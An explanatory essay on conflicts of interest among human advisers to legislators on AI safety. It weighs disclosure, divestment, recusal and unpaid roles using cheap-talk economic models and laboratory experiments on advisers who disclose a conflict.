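# Do disclosure, divestment, recusal and unpaid roles neutralize conflicts of interest in AI safety advice to legislators?

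## Conflicts of interest in AI safety advice and the four remedies

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as shares, pay or funding, could sway someone's professional judgement, whether or not it does. Medicine, law and finance have long struggled with such conflicts. These conflicts now matter in AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, because legislators are writing rules for a technology few of them know well, and many of the people who can explain it stand to gain or lose money from those rules. An engineer at an AI company may own stock in it, and the founder of a firm that tests AI models may advise on a bill that would make testing compulsory.

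Advisers with a conflict of interest usually offer one of four remedies: disclosing the interest, divesting it (selling it or giving it up), recusing themselves from the matter it touches, or working without pay. Whether a remedy neutralizes the conflict depends on whether it changes the adviser's advice and on how much of that advice the legislator decides to believe.

### A situation, not a misdeed

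The most widely used definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written by a committee of the US Institute of Medicine in 2009, defines a conflict as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary one. A doctor's primary interest is the patient's welfare. For an adviser to a legislator on AI safety, it would be an accurate account of the risks and of what a proposed rule would do about them.

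On this definition, finding a conflict is a judgment about the situation, not the person's character, so replying "I would never let money influence me" does not show that there is no conflict. The committee argued against investigating motives because outsiders can rarely establish them and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Advisers can also be influenced without noticing it, even by a small gift. *Why there are no "potential" conflicts of interest*, by McCoy and Emanuel (2017), argues that a conflict exists whenever the risk does, and that calling it "potential" confuses the conflict with the harm it might do.

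Asking legislators to judge the advice rather than the adviser's shareholdings works badly, because they would not need the adviser if they could check the advice themselves.

People who argue about conflicts of interest can't always define one. In the interviews for *Policy Actors' Perceptions of Conflicts of Interest and Alcohol Industry Engagement*, several people involved in British alcohol policy who held strong positions on the subject were amused and embarrassed to find that they couldn't give a definition, while industry representatives had less trouble.

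Conflicts also vary in severity. The Institute of Medicine committee asked how likely undue influence is, based on the size of the interest, the closeness of the relationship and the adviser's freedom of action. It then asked how much harm could follow, based on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects and whether anyone reviews it. Advice on AI legislation can raise concerns on most of these criteria. A stake in a young company can multiply in value or become worthless, a statute affects everyone it covers, and nobody reviews what an informal adviser told a staffer over the phone.

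### Whether convictions count

Shares, salaries, consulting fees and research grants are financial interests. Careers, friendships, reputation and convictions can also bias judgement, and the committee counted ambition and favours to friends among secondary interests. It defended the usual focus on money because money is easier to measure and to regulate fairly, without claiming that money corrupts more than other interests do.

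Scholars disagree about whether convictions count as conflicts of interest. In the Scottish case *McTear v. Imperial Tobacco* (2005), the judge thought the tobacco company's well-paid experts were less biased than the plaintiff's unpaid experts, who had devoted their careers to the research. Bero and Grundy (2016) open *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* with that ruling and dispute its reasoning. They say a true conflict of interest has three features. A person could in theory eliminate it, as one can sell shares but cannot undo one's training. It biases judgment in a consistent direction. Its effects can also extend well beyond one individual, as a sponsor's money can bias a whole literature. They argue that beliefs lack these features and are part of who a person is.

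They also cite an example of what happens when institutions ignore the distinction, an analysis of experts whom the US Food and Drug Administration kept off advisory committees for "intellectual" conflicts. Every such recusal led to a decision that favoured industry, and the agency had excluded nobody for supporting a product.

Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025), in *Understanding "interests"*, take the other side, arguing that status and recognition may drive people more than money does and that financial and non-financial interests are often tangled together. In AI safety, for example, someone might become convinced that AI is dangerous, found a company to make it safer, and end up with shares as a result. That person would still hold the conviction after selling the shares.

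Bero and Grundy have the stronger argument for the purpose of choosing remedies. Advisers cannot divest themselves of a belief, and recusing everyone with a view on AI risk would exclude the people who know the subject. The term "conflict of interest" is therefore best kept for ties that someone could cut, such as shares, pay and funding. But the objection is still valid on a narrower point, because cutting those ties does not by itself make an adviser neutral.

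### How advice reaches legislators

Legislators in 48 US states introduced 1,346 bills on AI in 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. AI has fast innovation, concentrated resources, and companies that know far more than officials do, all of which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists as conditions that make it easier for an industry to steer its own regulation.

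Testimony is the visible route by which the technology industry advises legislators. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses, eight of them under the technology industry alone. Five more had a present or past tie to the industry, mostly alongside academic or research work. Senators could also make claims sound more certain when they repeated them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among the technology's "enormously productive uses".

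Help with drafting is harder to see, because an adviser who supplies a definition or a threshold doesn't have to put their name on it. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* reports that outside groups as well as congressional staff now write bills with chatbots, and that the House's own lawyers spend longer repairing these drafts than they would spend writing them. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, compared AI bills by computer to trace how far model legislation, ready-made text that advocates offer to several legislatures, had spread.

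Legislators also get advice in private briefings. According to Transformer, Congress relies on industry briefings and on fellows, specialists who work temporarily in congressional offices and are often paid by an outside funder. Advisory panels are more formal. Leach recalls that a former Google chief executive chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which recommended public funding for AI research infrastructure in 2020.

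Legislators also rely on outside evaluations, which are tests of AI models by someone other than the developer. Having the government run these tests does not guarantee independence. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News in November, said the White House had recently asked officials at the Commerce Department's nominally independent centre for AI safety to report informally to a White House office.

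Written comments on proposed rules go to agencies, not legislators, but researchers can count the evidence in them. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 comments on 40 US proposals and requests for information. At equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. The paper distinguishes an "issue advocate", who uses evidence to narrow the choice to a favoured policy, from an "honest broker", who widens the choice. Citation counts don't measure bias, however, because a one-sided comment can cite many sources.

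### Who gains from what

There are financial interests on both sides of the debate over regulation, and company staff do not all have the same interest in it. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and evaluations before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the big US laboratories are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce their commercial advantage. Experts who spoke to the Associated Press for PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to set the terms of their own safety rules.

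Other companies would lose from restrictions. Nvidia, which sells the chips that open-weight models run on, signed a letter in July 2026 with Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 others against "premature restrictions" on those models (Su, 2026, *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). Investors have a similar stake. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* reports that venture capitalists at a San Francisco technology week were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach.

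Founders of safety firms have the opposite interest, because a law that requires tests or audits creates customers for the firms that sell them. Critics accused the firm Gray Swan of this conflict when one of its founders was backing a California AI safety bill. Nonprofits have no shareholders, but their donors can be a source of conflict. Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of the AI company Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI. A conflict that reaches an adviser through a donor's holdings in this way is a funder-level conflict.

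Funding can skew advice even if it changes no adviser's mind. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds sincere researchers whose views already suit it and doesn't interfere with their work. They say what they would have said anyway, but the funding means legislators hear more from them. The same reasoning applies to a philanthropist who funds only people worried about AI.

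The term "conflict of interest" doesn't fit declared company representatives well. Wiersma and colleagues discuss an Australian fertility company whose code of conduct tells its doctors that their primary responsibility is to the company and its shareholders. The philosopher Christopher Mayes argues that if such arrangements spread, the term will lose its meaning, because there will be no agreed primary interest for money to conflict with. A chief executive before a Senate committee is in much the same position, and the senators know it. Advisers whom legislators take to be independent are harder cases.

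### The four remedies

Suppose a state senator asks an engineer how many outside safety tests a year the law should require for large AI models, and the engineer owns shares in a company that sells such tests.

Disclosure means telling the senator about the shares and keeping them. It cuts one link, the listener's ignorance, and leaves the correcting to the listener. It also requires people to do it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than a thousand people on Meta's research blog whom the company had funded or given fellowships, and found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged its money. (People and publications are different units, so the gap gives no exact rate of omission.)

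Divestment removes the financial interest itself, because the engineer sells the shares, donates them or gives them back. It doesn't remove the hope of a later job in the industry, which can't be sold or given away.

Recusal removes the adviser's part in the decision. The engineer keeps the shares but says nothing about the testing clause. *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals* points out that judges do this when they could profit from a case. But legislators then lose what the engineer knows about testing, which may have been the reason they consulted the engineer.

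In an unpaid role, the engineer advises for nothing or for a token sum such as one dollar, but keeps the shares, which may be worth far more than any fee. Working for free also does not always impress the listener, as the plaintiff's experts found in the Scottish tobacco case.

### Three tests

Three tests can show whether one of these remedies works. The first is whether it reduces bias in the advice, meaning the gap between what the adviser recommends and what the same adviser would recommend without the interest. The second is whether the legislator discounts the advice by the amount of that bias. The third is whether trust becomes warranted, meaning that it matches how reliable the advice is. The Institute of Medicine committee wrote that people who rely on professionals "must have good reason to trust their decisions". Higher trust alone is not enough, because a remedy that makes a legislator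 comfortable with bad advice does damage.

An adviser's bias and a legislator's correction for it do not always change together. Suppose an engineer would recommend two tests a year, but recommends four because of shares the engineer owns. The engineer discloses the shares and still recommends four, so the senator subtracts two and writes two tests into the bill. The disclosure didn't reduce the bias, but the senator corrected for it exactly. Suppose instead that the engineer sells the shares and recommends two. If the senator remembers the shares, doubts the sale and subtracts two again, the bill will require no tests, even though the advice is no longer biased.

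### What the evidence can and cannot show

Nobody can observe the number the engineer would have given without the shares, and each kind of evidence deals with this problem differently. Economic models show what a self-interested adviser and a rational listener would do, which reveals the assumptions a remedy needs but not whether people behave that way. In an experiment, the researcher can measure bias by knowing the right answer and assigning conflicts at random, but the participants are usually strangers playing for small sums. Field data from medicine and finance involve real careers and real money, but doctors who accept company payments may differ from those who refuse in ways that no dataset records. Cases from AI policy involve the relevant people and setting but have no comparison group, and even the direction of influence can be hard to tell. For example, Leach compares a remark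 by Nvidia's William Dally, that the AI genie is out of the bottle, with Senator Cory Booker's use of the same image, but Booker used it in the first hearing and Dally in the third.

Findings about doctors and brokers may also not apply to lawmakers. A patient typically hears from one doctor and wants to trust that doctor, while a legislator hears from rival advisers and is used to being suspicious. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders. Discounting advice too much could therefore be as real a danger as discounting it too little. Legislators also have donors and party positions, and may want an expert mainly to help them defend a vote they have already decided on. An investor eventually sees whether a broker's tip was good, but a law meant to prevent a rare catastrophe may never produce a result that anyone can check.

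Disclosure also may not reveal the direction of an adviser's bias. A patient who learns that a doctor takes a drug company's money knows the doctor has a reason to favour that company's drug, and so knows which way to correct. But OpenAI has asked for mandatory rules while Nvidia has signed letters against restrictions, so a legislator who learns only that an adviser owns "AI shares" does not know whether the adviser has a reason to favour regulation or oppose it.

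## What economic models of biased advice predict

In the earlier example, the engineer did not react when the senator subtracted two tests from the engineer's four. An engineer who expected the subtraction might ask for six. Economists have studied this reaction since *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) set out the standard model of "cheap talk", which is advice that takes no money or effort to give and that the listener cannot check.

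### Why only rough advice is credible

In the model, an adviser (here, an engineer) knows the true risk from some kind of AI system, and a decision maker (a senator) does not. The risk lies on a scale from 0 to 1, and the senator thinks every value is equally likely. The senator chooses how strict a rule to write, on the same scale, and wants the strictness to match the risk. The engineer wants it to exceed the risk by b, a bias that both of them know about. Each of them loses the square of the distance between the actual rule and the one they want, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

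If b is 0.05 and the true risk is 0.30, the engineer wants a rule of 0.35. If the senator took figures at face value, the engineer would say 0.35. But the senator knows this and subtracts 0.05, so the engineer says 0.40, the senator then subtracts 0.10, and so on. The adjustments never settle on an exact figure, because the engineer always gains by adding a little more.

An adviser with a slight bias can still be truthful when making rough statements. Suppose an engineer advising a senator can say only that a risk is "low", "medium" or "high", and the senator responds to each word with a very different rule. When the risk is low, an engineer who wants slightly stricter rules than the senator does will usually still say "low", because "medium" would bring a much stricter rule than even the engineer wants. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium (a pattern of advice and response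 that neither side gains by leaving), the adviser divides the scale into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth.

The size of b determines the intervals. The senator's best reply to a message is the midpoint of its interval. At the boundary between two intervals, the engineer must be indifferent between the two midpoints, so the engineer's preferred rule there, the boundary plus b, must lie halfway between them. If the lower interval has length L and the upper one length M, the halfway point lies (M − L)/4 above the boundary. So M − L = 4b, and each interval is 4b longer than the one below it.

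With a bias of b = 1/20, each interval is 0.2 longer than the last. Three intervals of lengths x, x + 0.2 and x + 0.4 must add up to 1, so x is 0.133 and the boundaries are at 0.133 and 0.467. The senator then writes a rule of 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. A fourth interval doesn't fit, because the extra lengths alone would add up to 1.2. With b = 1/40, the step is 0.1 and four intervals fit, with boundaries at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the general condition that N messages need a b below 1/(2N(N − 1)), so an adviser whose b is 1/4 or more can say nothing credible.

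The senator's expected loss is the sum of the cubed interval lengths, divided by 12, because the truth falls in an interval of length L with probability L and the average squared error there is L²/12. The loss is 0.0159 for b = 1/20 and 0.0083 for b = 1/40. With no advice, there is one interval of length 1, and the loss is 1/12, or 0.0833.

In this equilibrium the engineer never fools the senator on average, because the senator discounts the advice by exactly the right amount and can trust it on that basis. The bias still does damage because it makes the advice less detailed. It hurts the engineer too, whose expected loss is the senator's plus b². Jain and Roy show that both sides prefer more messages to fewer.

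There is also always a worse equilibrium, in which the senator ignores everything the engineer says, so the engineer has no reason to say anything useful. Jain and Roy set it aside because both sides prefer an informative one. But a legislature that has lost patience with an entire industry may have trouble leaving the worse equilibrium.

### What each remedy changes

The four remedies affect different parts of this model. The table starts with an engineer who has a bias of 1/20, all of it from owning shares.

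| What happens | What the senator can learn | Senator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer keeps the shares and the senator knows | Which of three intervals | 0.016 |
| The engineer sells enough to halve the bias | Which of four intervals | 0.008 |
| The engineer sells everything and the senator believes it | The exact risk | 0 |
| The engineer sells everything and the senator doesn't believe it | Which of three intervals | 0.014 |
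| The engineer steps aside and nobody takes over | Nothing | 0.083 |

Divestment shrinks b, which is the best thing an adviser can do in the model. But almost all of the benefit depends on the senator believing in the sale. A senator who still assumes a bias of 1/20 will keep offering the same three rules, and the honest engineer can only pick the nearest one. The loss then falls by about a tenth, whereas a sale the senator believed would remove it entirely. In this model, even a genuine divestment does little good if nobody outside can verify it.

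If the engineer is recused, the senator gets no message, and the senator's loss is five times what it was with the engineer's biased advice. Recusal therefore helps only if the engineer's bias, b, was so large that the engineer had nothing credible to say, or if someone equally informed and less biased takes over.

Working without pay removes only the part of b that comes from pay, which is often zero. A flat fee doesn't depend on what the engineer recommends, so waiving it leaves b unchanged. Suppose instead that the engineer's shares account for 0.04 of b, and a consulting contract that would grow under a strict law accounts for the other 0.01. Giving up the contract lowers the senator's loss from 0.016 to 0.013.

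Disclosure has no effect here because the senator already knows b. It matters only when the listener is ignorant or mistaken about the bias, and even then it can make things worse. If a senator suspects nothing and adopts the engineer's figure, every rule comes out about 0.05 too strict, for an expected loss of roughly 0.0024. A well-informed and suspicious senator has an expected loss of 0.0159, because suspicion makes the advice vague, and the vagueness does more harm than a small error in a known direction.

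This doesn't justify credulity in general, because with a bias of 0.4 the same trusting senator loses 0.117, more than with no adviser. But it explains why Jain and Roy find that a ceiling on an adviser's discretion handles small conflicts well, provided the decision maker can commit in advance to following the advice below the ceiling, which legislators can rarely do.

### When compulsory disclosure hurts both sides

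In *When Mandatory Disclosure Hurts*, Li and Madarász (2008) studied advice to decision makers who are unsure of the adviser's bias. A legislator told only that an adviser owns "AI shares" would be in that position. They found that in many scenarios both the adviser and the decision maker do better if the adviser doesn't have to disclose the bias.

The worked example can be adapted to show why. Suppose the senator knows that the engineer's stake shifts the engineer's preferred rule by 1/20, but thinks it equally likely to shift it up or down. The engineer recommends that preferred rule, say 0.35. The true risk is then equally likely to be 0.30 or 0.40, so the senator's best response is to adopt 0.35. The engineer gets exactly the desired rule and so has no reason to exaggerate. A small adjustment is needed near the ends of the scale, where the senator writes no rule below 0.05 or above 0.95.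 The senator's expected loss is about 0.0023. If the engineer must reveal the direction of the shift, the senator corrects for it and the engineer exaggerates to offset the correction. Their communication is then reduced to three rough messages, and the expected loss rises to 0.0159.

*Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (Li and Liu, 2022) sets out the conditions this result requires. The decision maker must be unsure of the direction of the bias, the bias must not be too large, the adviser must know the truth perfectly, and the adviser's statements must be impossible to check. Li's precursor to that paper, *To Disclose or Not to Disclose*, showed that the decision maker does better when the odds of the possible biases are more even.

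AI advice fits these conditions poorly. A senator can usually guess from a witness's employer or past statements which way the witness leans, and nobody knows the risk from advanced AI nearly as precisely as the model assumes. So Li and Madarász do not give legislators a good reason to let advisers hide their shares, though they do refute the common assumption that more disclosure can only help.

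The effect of disclosure depends on what the adviser can say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of this literature into cheap talk and models in which advisers may withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. Forecasts of catastrophe resemble cheap talk, while a safety test with a published method is closer to checkable evidence. Li and Liu use the model with checkable evidence and find that disclosure helps the decision maker unless the bias is small and the adviser is often ignorant. In that case, disclosure can lead the decision maker to misread silence. If the senator knows that the engineer favours strict rules and the engineer presents no evidence, the senator infers that the evidence must be reassuring and writes a laxer rule. That inference is a mistake if the engineer was silent only because they knew nothing. Such ignorance is common in AI safety, so the exception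 could matter in practice.

Advisers also decide how much to find out. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2021) models a seller who earns more on some goods than on others and reveals evidence selectively to steer buyers towards the profitable ones. Once buyers can see the seller's profit on each item, the seller loses this motive for revealing evidence, and may reveal less and investigate less. But in the model, transparency about profits reduces what the seller reveals only if the seller has committed beforehand to a rule about what to reveal. Without such a commitment, transparency improves what the seller reveals, though it may still weaken the motive to investigate. An engineer advising a staffer by phone has made no such commitment, so the ordinary argument for disclosure holds up better in that case.

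*Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024) models an adviser who describes their own bias before giving advice, with nobody checking the description. A lone adviser never gives an honest description that affects the decision, because no set of responses by the listener gives both mildly and strongly biased advisers a reason to be honest. When two advisers compete for the same appointment, they sometimes do. An audited register is therefore a different kind of disclosure from an adviser's unchecked assurance at the start of a meeting.

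### When companies choose the size of the bias

The models so far treat the adviser's bias, b, as fixed. In finance, companies set it by paying commissions. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011) models an adviser who recommends product A or B to a customer, earns a commission of f(A) or f(B) on whichever one sells, and values a suitable sale at w more than an unsuitable one. The adviser recommends A whenever the probability that it suits the customer exceeds 1/2 − (f(A) − f(B))/2w. If A pays $400 more and w is $1,000, the threshold drops to 0.3, so the adviser will recommend A to some customers for whom B is more than twice as likely to be suitable.

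Customers who suspect commissions, whom Inderst and Ottaviani call wary, estimate them correctly on average without seeing them. Disclosure still lowers commissions, because a company that raises a visible commission has to cut its price when customers think less of the recommendation, while a company that raises a hidden one does not. Lower commissions do not always improve advice. If two competing companies have equal costs, their commissions offset each other and advice is unbiased with or without disclosure. If one has lower costs, disclosure reduces its commissions more and shifts recommendations towards its higher-cost rival. That shift is harmful when the adviser already cares a lot about suitability and useful when the adviser cares little.

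Naive customers believe the threshold is always 1/2, so a company can raise its price and its commission together without arousing suspicion. In *Financial Advice* (2012), also by Inderst and Ottaviani, the most profitable arrangement with such customers is to charge them nothing for the advice and collect the money through the product. They cite a survey of about 6,000 recent buyers of investment products in Europe, more than half of whom thought financial advisers or a provider's own staff gave completely independent advice. Inderst and Ottaviani favour disclosure as an "eye opener" for naive customers, and would consider caps or bans on commissions if people fail to notice the disclosure during a face-to-face meeting.

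A few of these results carry over to legislators. A bill has no price that falls when a company's influence becomes visible, so the only penalty for funding an adviser openly is that legislators may believe the adviser less. If they don't, disclosure will not restrain the funder. Rival payments can't be counted on to cancel out either, because chip makers, AI laboratories and safety philanthropists mostly pay different people, and nothing makes their budgets equal. The result about free advice applies most directly. In the model, a market with naive listeners produces advice that is free to them and paid for by someone else. The fact that an adviser charges a legislator nothing therefore doesn't show that no one has an interest in the advice.

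Conflicted pay can also be useful. Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *How (not) to pay for advice*, find that when customers are wary, commissions can give advisers a reason to learn which product suits which customer. Similarly, the engineer may understand testing because of a financial stake in it. The engineer would keep that knowledge after selling the shares, but a rule barring advisers from holding any such stake might leave fewer people with a reason to learn.

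### Advisers who want opposite things

A legislator can also consult a second adviser. Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001) examines when this helps, using a model in which a decision maker hears two informed experts in turn. Hearing both is always better than hearing one if the experts are biased in opposite directions, but never better if they are biased in the same direction. Even with opposing biases, a single round of testimony does not reveal everything the experts know, though an extended debate with a chance to rebut can.

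The intuition is that advice is more credible when it goes against the adviser's interest. If the engineer who would gain from strict rules agrees with a chip company's economist that some risk is small, the senator has good reason to believe it, because the engineer had a motive to say otherwise. The senator has no such reason to believe two founders of testing firms who agree that the risk is large, since both would gain from strict rules.

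The direction of each witness's interest therefore matters, not the witness's sector. OpenAI and Nvidia are both industry, but they might make a useful pair on a bill that would restrict open-weight models, because their interests may point in opposite directions. A professor funded by a safety philanthropist and the founder of an auditing company might look like a balanced panel but lean the same way.

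Opposed witnesses can reveal the truth only if they know it, and the model assumes that they do. Onuchic recounts a result by Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) in which investigating takes effort and each adviser relies on the others' efforts. A decision maker may then prefer one biased expert to several, even when the additional experts have the opposite bias. On a technical clause that few people understand, a second witness might add an opposing opinion but no knowledge. To balance a hearing, someone also has to work out which witnesses have opposed interests, so witnesses must disclose the direction of their stakes.

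### What the models leave out

Most of these models describe a single conversation, but advisers and legislative staff often deal with each other for years. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) shows that repeated interaction can keep advice useful however large the bias, though less useful as the bias grows. It assumes that after every round each side can essentially see how the other behaved. This assumption is reasonable for claims about what a definition in a bill will cover, which lawyers can test within months, but poor for claims about a catastrophe that may never happen.

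Self-deception is a bigger omission. The engineer in the model knows the risk is 0.30 and deliberately reports a different figure. Real advisers with shares may look at the same evidence and sincerely conclude that it is 0.35. This bias would be easier to correct if the senator knew its size, because a sincere adviser does not inflate the figure to offset the expected correction. The senator could subtract the bias and recover the exact truth. But nobody knows the size, including the adviser, and a list of shareholdings doesn't reveal it. Divestment also becomes less reliable, since advisers may keep the belief after selling the shares.

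The models also leave out social pressure. Their senator discounts advice without any discomfort, while a real person face to face with an adviser may find it awkward to act on an open suspicion. The models also assume that disclosure leaves the adviser's bias, b, unchanged, but some laboratory experiments suggest that it makes advisers feel freer to exaggerate and listeners more reluctant to show distrust. Inderst and Ottaviani knew of this evidence when they wrote *Financial Advice* and suspected that such effects would fade as both sides got used to disclosure.

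## Laboratory experiments on advisers who disclose a conflict

In the cheap-talk model, when both sides know about a conflict, the adviser exaggerates and the listener corrects by exactly the right amount. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had students play a similar game with jars of coins. They found that disclosure made advisers exaggerate more and that listeners corrected too little. Most later experiments are attempts to repeat, explain or overturn that result.

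### The jars of coins

The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and randomly assigned each to be an adviser or an estimator. Advisers examined a jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. An experimenter shuffled the suggestions and gave one to each estimator, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and then estimated its value. The participants did this for six jars.

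Estimators earned $5 for an answer within 50 cents of the truth, less for a worse answer, and nothing if they were off by more than $5. Some advisers were paid on the same scale, so they benefited when the estimator was accurate. The others had a conflict of interest, because they earned $1 if the estimator's answer was slightly too high, rising to $5.50 if it was more than $5 too high. For about half of these advisers, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser was paid. Estimators advised by the other half saw no such note. Every adviser also gave a private estimate of each jar's value and earned up to $2 for its accuracy, so the researchers could compare what advisers recommended with what they believed.

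Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages per jar:

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
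| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested about $3 more than they privately believed, and advisers with a disclosed one suggested about $7 more. Estimators who read the disclosure set their estimates further from the advice, by about $2.50 on average, but the advice was $4 higher. They earned a fifth less than estimators who didn't know about the conflict, while their advisers earned a quarter more.

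The evidence is firmer for the advisers than for the estimators. The fall in estimators' earnings just missed statistical significance, and the extra discounting could have been chance. Almost everyone also guessed too low, so inflated advice sometimes pushed estimators towards the truth, and discounting it could push them away. With disclosure, the average answer was within two cents of the average true value of $18.16, but estimators seem to have lost money because their individual answers were further off in both directions. When Cain recalculated earnings using what unconflicted advisers believed the jars were worth, the loss from disclosure was larger and statistically significant.

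### House prices and a direct replication

The three researchers then ran a version with houses, which people could judge better. It became the main study in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. According to Cain's dissertation, 261 people took part, and estimators guessed the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses. Advisers had extra information, including each house's tax-assessed value and recent sale prices nearby. Each adviser stayed with the same estimator for all four houses, so advisers could build a reputation. Those who had to disclose a conflict wrote the warning by hand.

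The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000 and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000. Estimators discounted the advice by about $11,000 when they did not know about the conflict and $26,000 when they did. This time the extra discounting was statistically significant, but it offset only about three-quarters of the extra exaggeration. Estimators earned $1.86 per house when there was no conflict, $1.37 with a hidden conflict and $0.87 with a disclosed one.

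Sunita Sah, a management scholar, repeated this study in 2019 with slight changes on the estimators' side. Advisers again exaggerated more when they had to disclose, but Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure led estimators to give higher answers, become less accurate or discount the advice more. When she pooled her data with the original study's, estimators did end up financially worse off with disclosure. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, counts her replication as successful, but the harm to estimators is less well established than the change in advisers' behavior.

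In another game, however, the harm to listeners was large. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, paired 97 advisers with 97 listeners from the Pittsburgh area. The adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and learned that 409 were filled. The listener saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for guessing the number of filled dots to within ten. The adviser earned $5 if the guess was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. When the conflict was hidden, advisers overstated the number by 29 on average and listeners guessed 14 too high. When it was disclosed, advisers overstated the number by 92 and listeners guessed 100 too high, even though they reported less trust in the advice.

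### Two reasons to exaggerate

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes two ways disclosure could make advice worse. In strategic exaggeration, advisers inflate their advice to offset the discount they expect, as the engineer does by asking for six tests instead of four. In moral licensing, advisers feel freer to act in their own interest because they have done something that seems honest. They might think that a listener who has been warned can look after themselves.

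Both explanations assume that advisers hold back when their conflict is hidden. As Loewenstein and colleagues point out, a completely selfish adviser would exaggerate as much as possible even without disclosure. In the jar game, advisers needed estimators to guess more than $5 too high to earn the top payment, but those with a hidden conflict suggested values only $2 above the truth on average. Advisers held back less when the conflict was disclosed.

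The two explanations are hard to separate by watching advisers play, because both predict higher numbers, so the 2011 paper includes a study of each. In the study of strategic exaggeration, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down because they expected listeners to reject an obvious exaggeration. In the study of moral licensing, people judged it less unethical to give biased advice with the intention of misleading someone if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first.

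Loewenstein and colleagues call this strong evidence for moral licensing. It is strong evidence about attitudes, because people judging someone else's conduct aren't trying to offset a discount they expect listeners to apply to their advice. But it doesn't show how much of the extra $4 in the jar game came from advisers feeling less guilty. The experiments do suggest that advisers need not disclose the conflict themselves for the effect to occur, since exaggeration rose both when a printed note disclosed it and when advisers wrote the disclosure by hand.

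Strategic exaggeration helps an engineer only if the listener discounts the number. If a senator responds to a disclosed stake by ignoring the number and asking for the data behind the recommendation, the engineer has little reason to inflate the number. But an engineer who feels entitled to exaggerate after disclosing might do so anyway.

### Settings where disclosure restrains advisers

Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, let listeners turn an adviser away or punish a bad one, which the estimators in the jar game could not do. They paired 202 students as investors and advisers. The investor had to predict a hidden number between 1 and 100, and could stake up to 100 points, worth $10, on the prediction. A prediction within ten of the right answer doubled the stake, and any other halved it. The adviser knew that the number was between 26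 and 50, so the honest suggestion was 38. But the adviser earned a bonus equal to 40% of the number the investor predicted, if the investor staked anything.

In some sessions the investor could also commit to having the adviser fined for bad advice. An investor who did so lost 10 points if the prediction failed, and the adviser lost 25 points if the suggestion was more than ten away from the right answer. The fine slightly exceeded the most an adviser could gain by persuading a trusting investor to predict 100 instead of 38.

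Without fines, advisers' suggestions were off by 20 points on average when the conflict was hidden and by 15 when it was disclosed. That difference could have been chance, but disclosure did not make the advice worse. Church and Kuang think this is because advisers had to appear unbiased to attract any investment. Among investors who knew about the conflict, 22% staked nothing, while all those who didn't know staked something.

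Fines had no effect on the advice when the conflict was hidden, but when it was disclosed, they reduced the average error in advisers' suggestions to 10 points. Investors' predictions also became more accurate, and they earned an average of 134 points, compared with 93 with neither disclosure nor fines. Only 15% of the investors who knew about the conflict chose to have a bad adviser fined, so the average expected penalty was less than four points. Advisers seem to have responded to the possibility of a fine much more than its likelihood justified.

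Church and Kuang acknowledge that the threat of punishment would be weaker where bad luck could explain bad advice. This seriously limits its use in AI safety, because a legislator could not fairly punish an adviser for predicting a catastrophe that a good law may have prevented.

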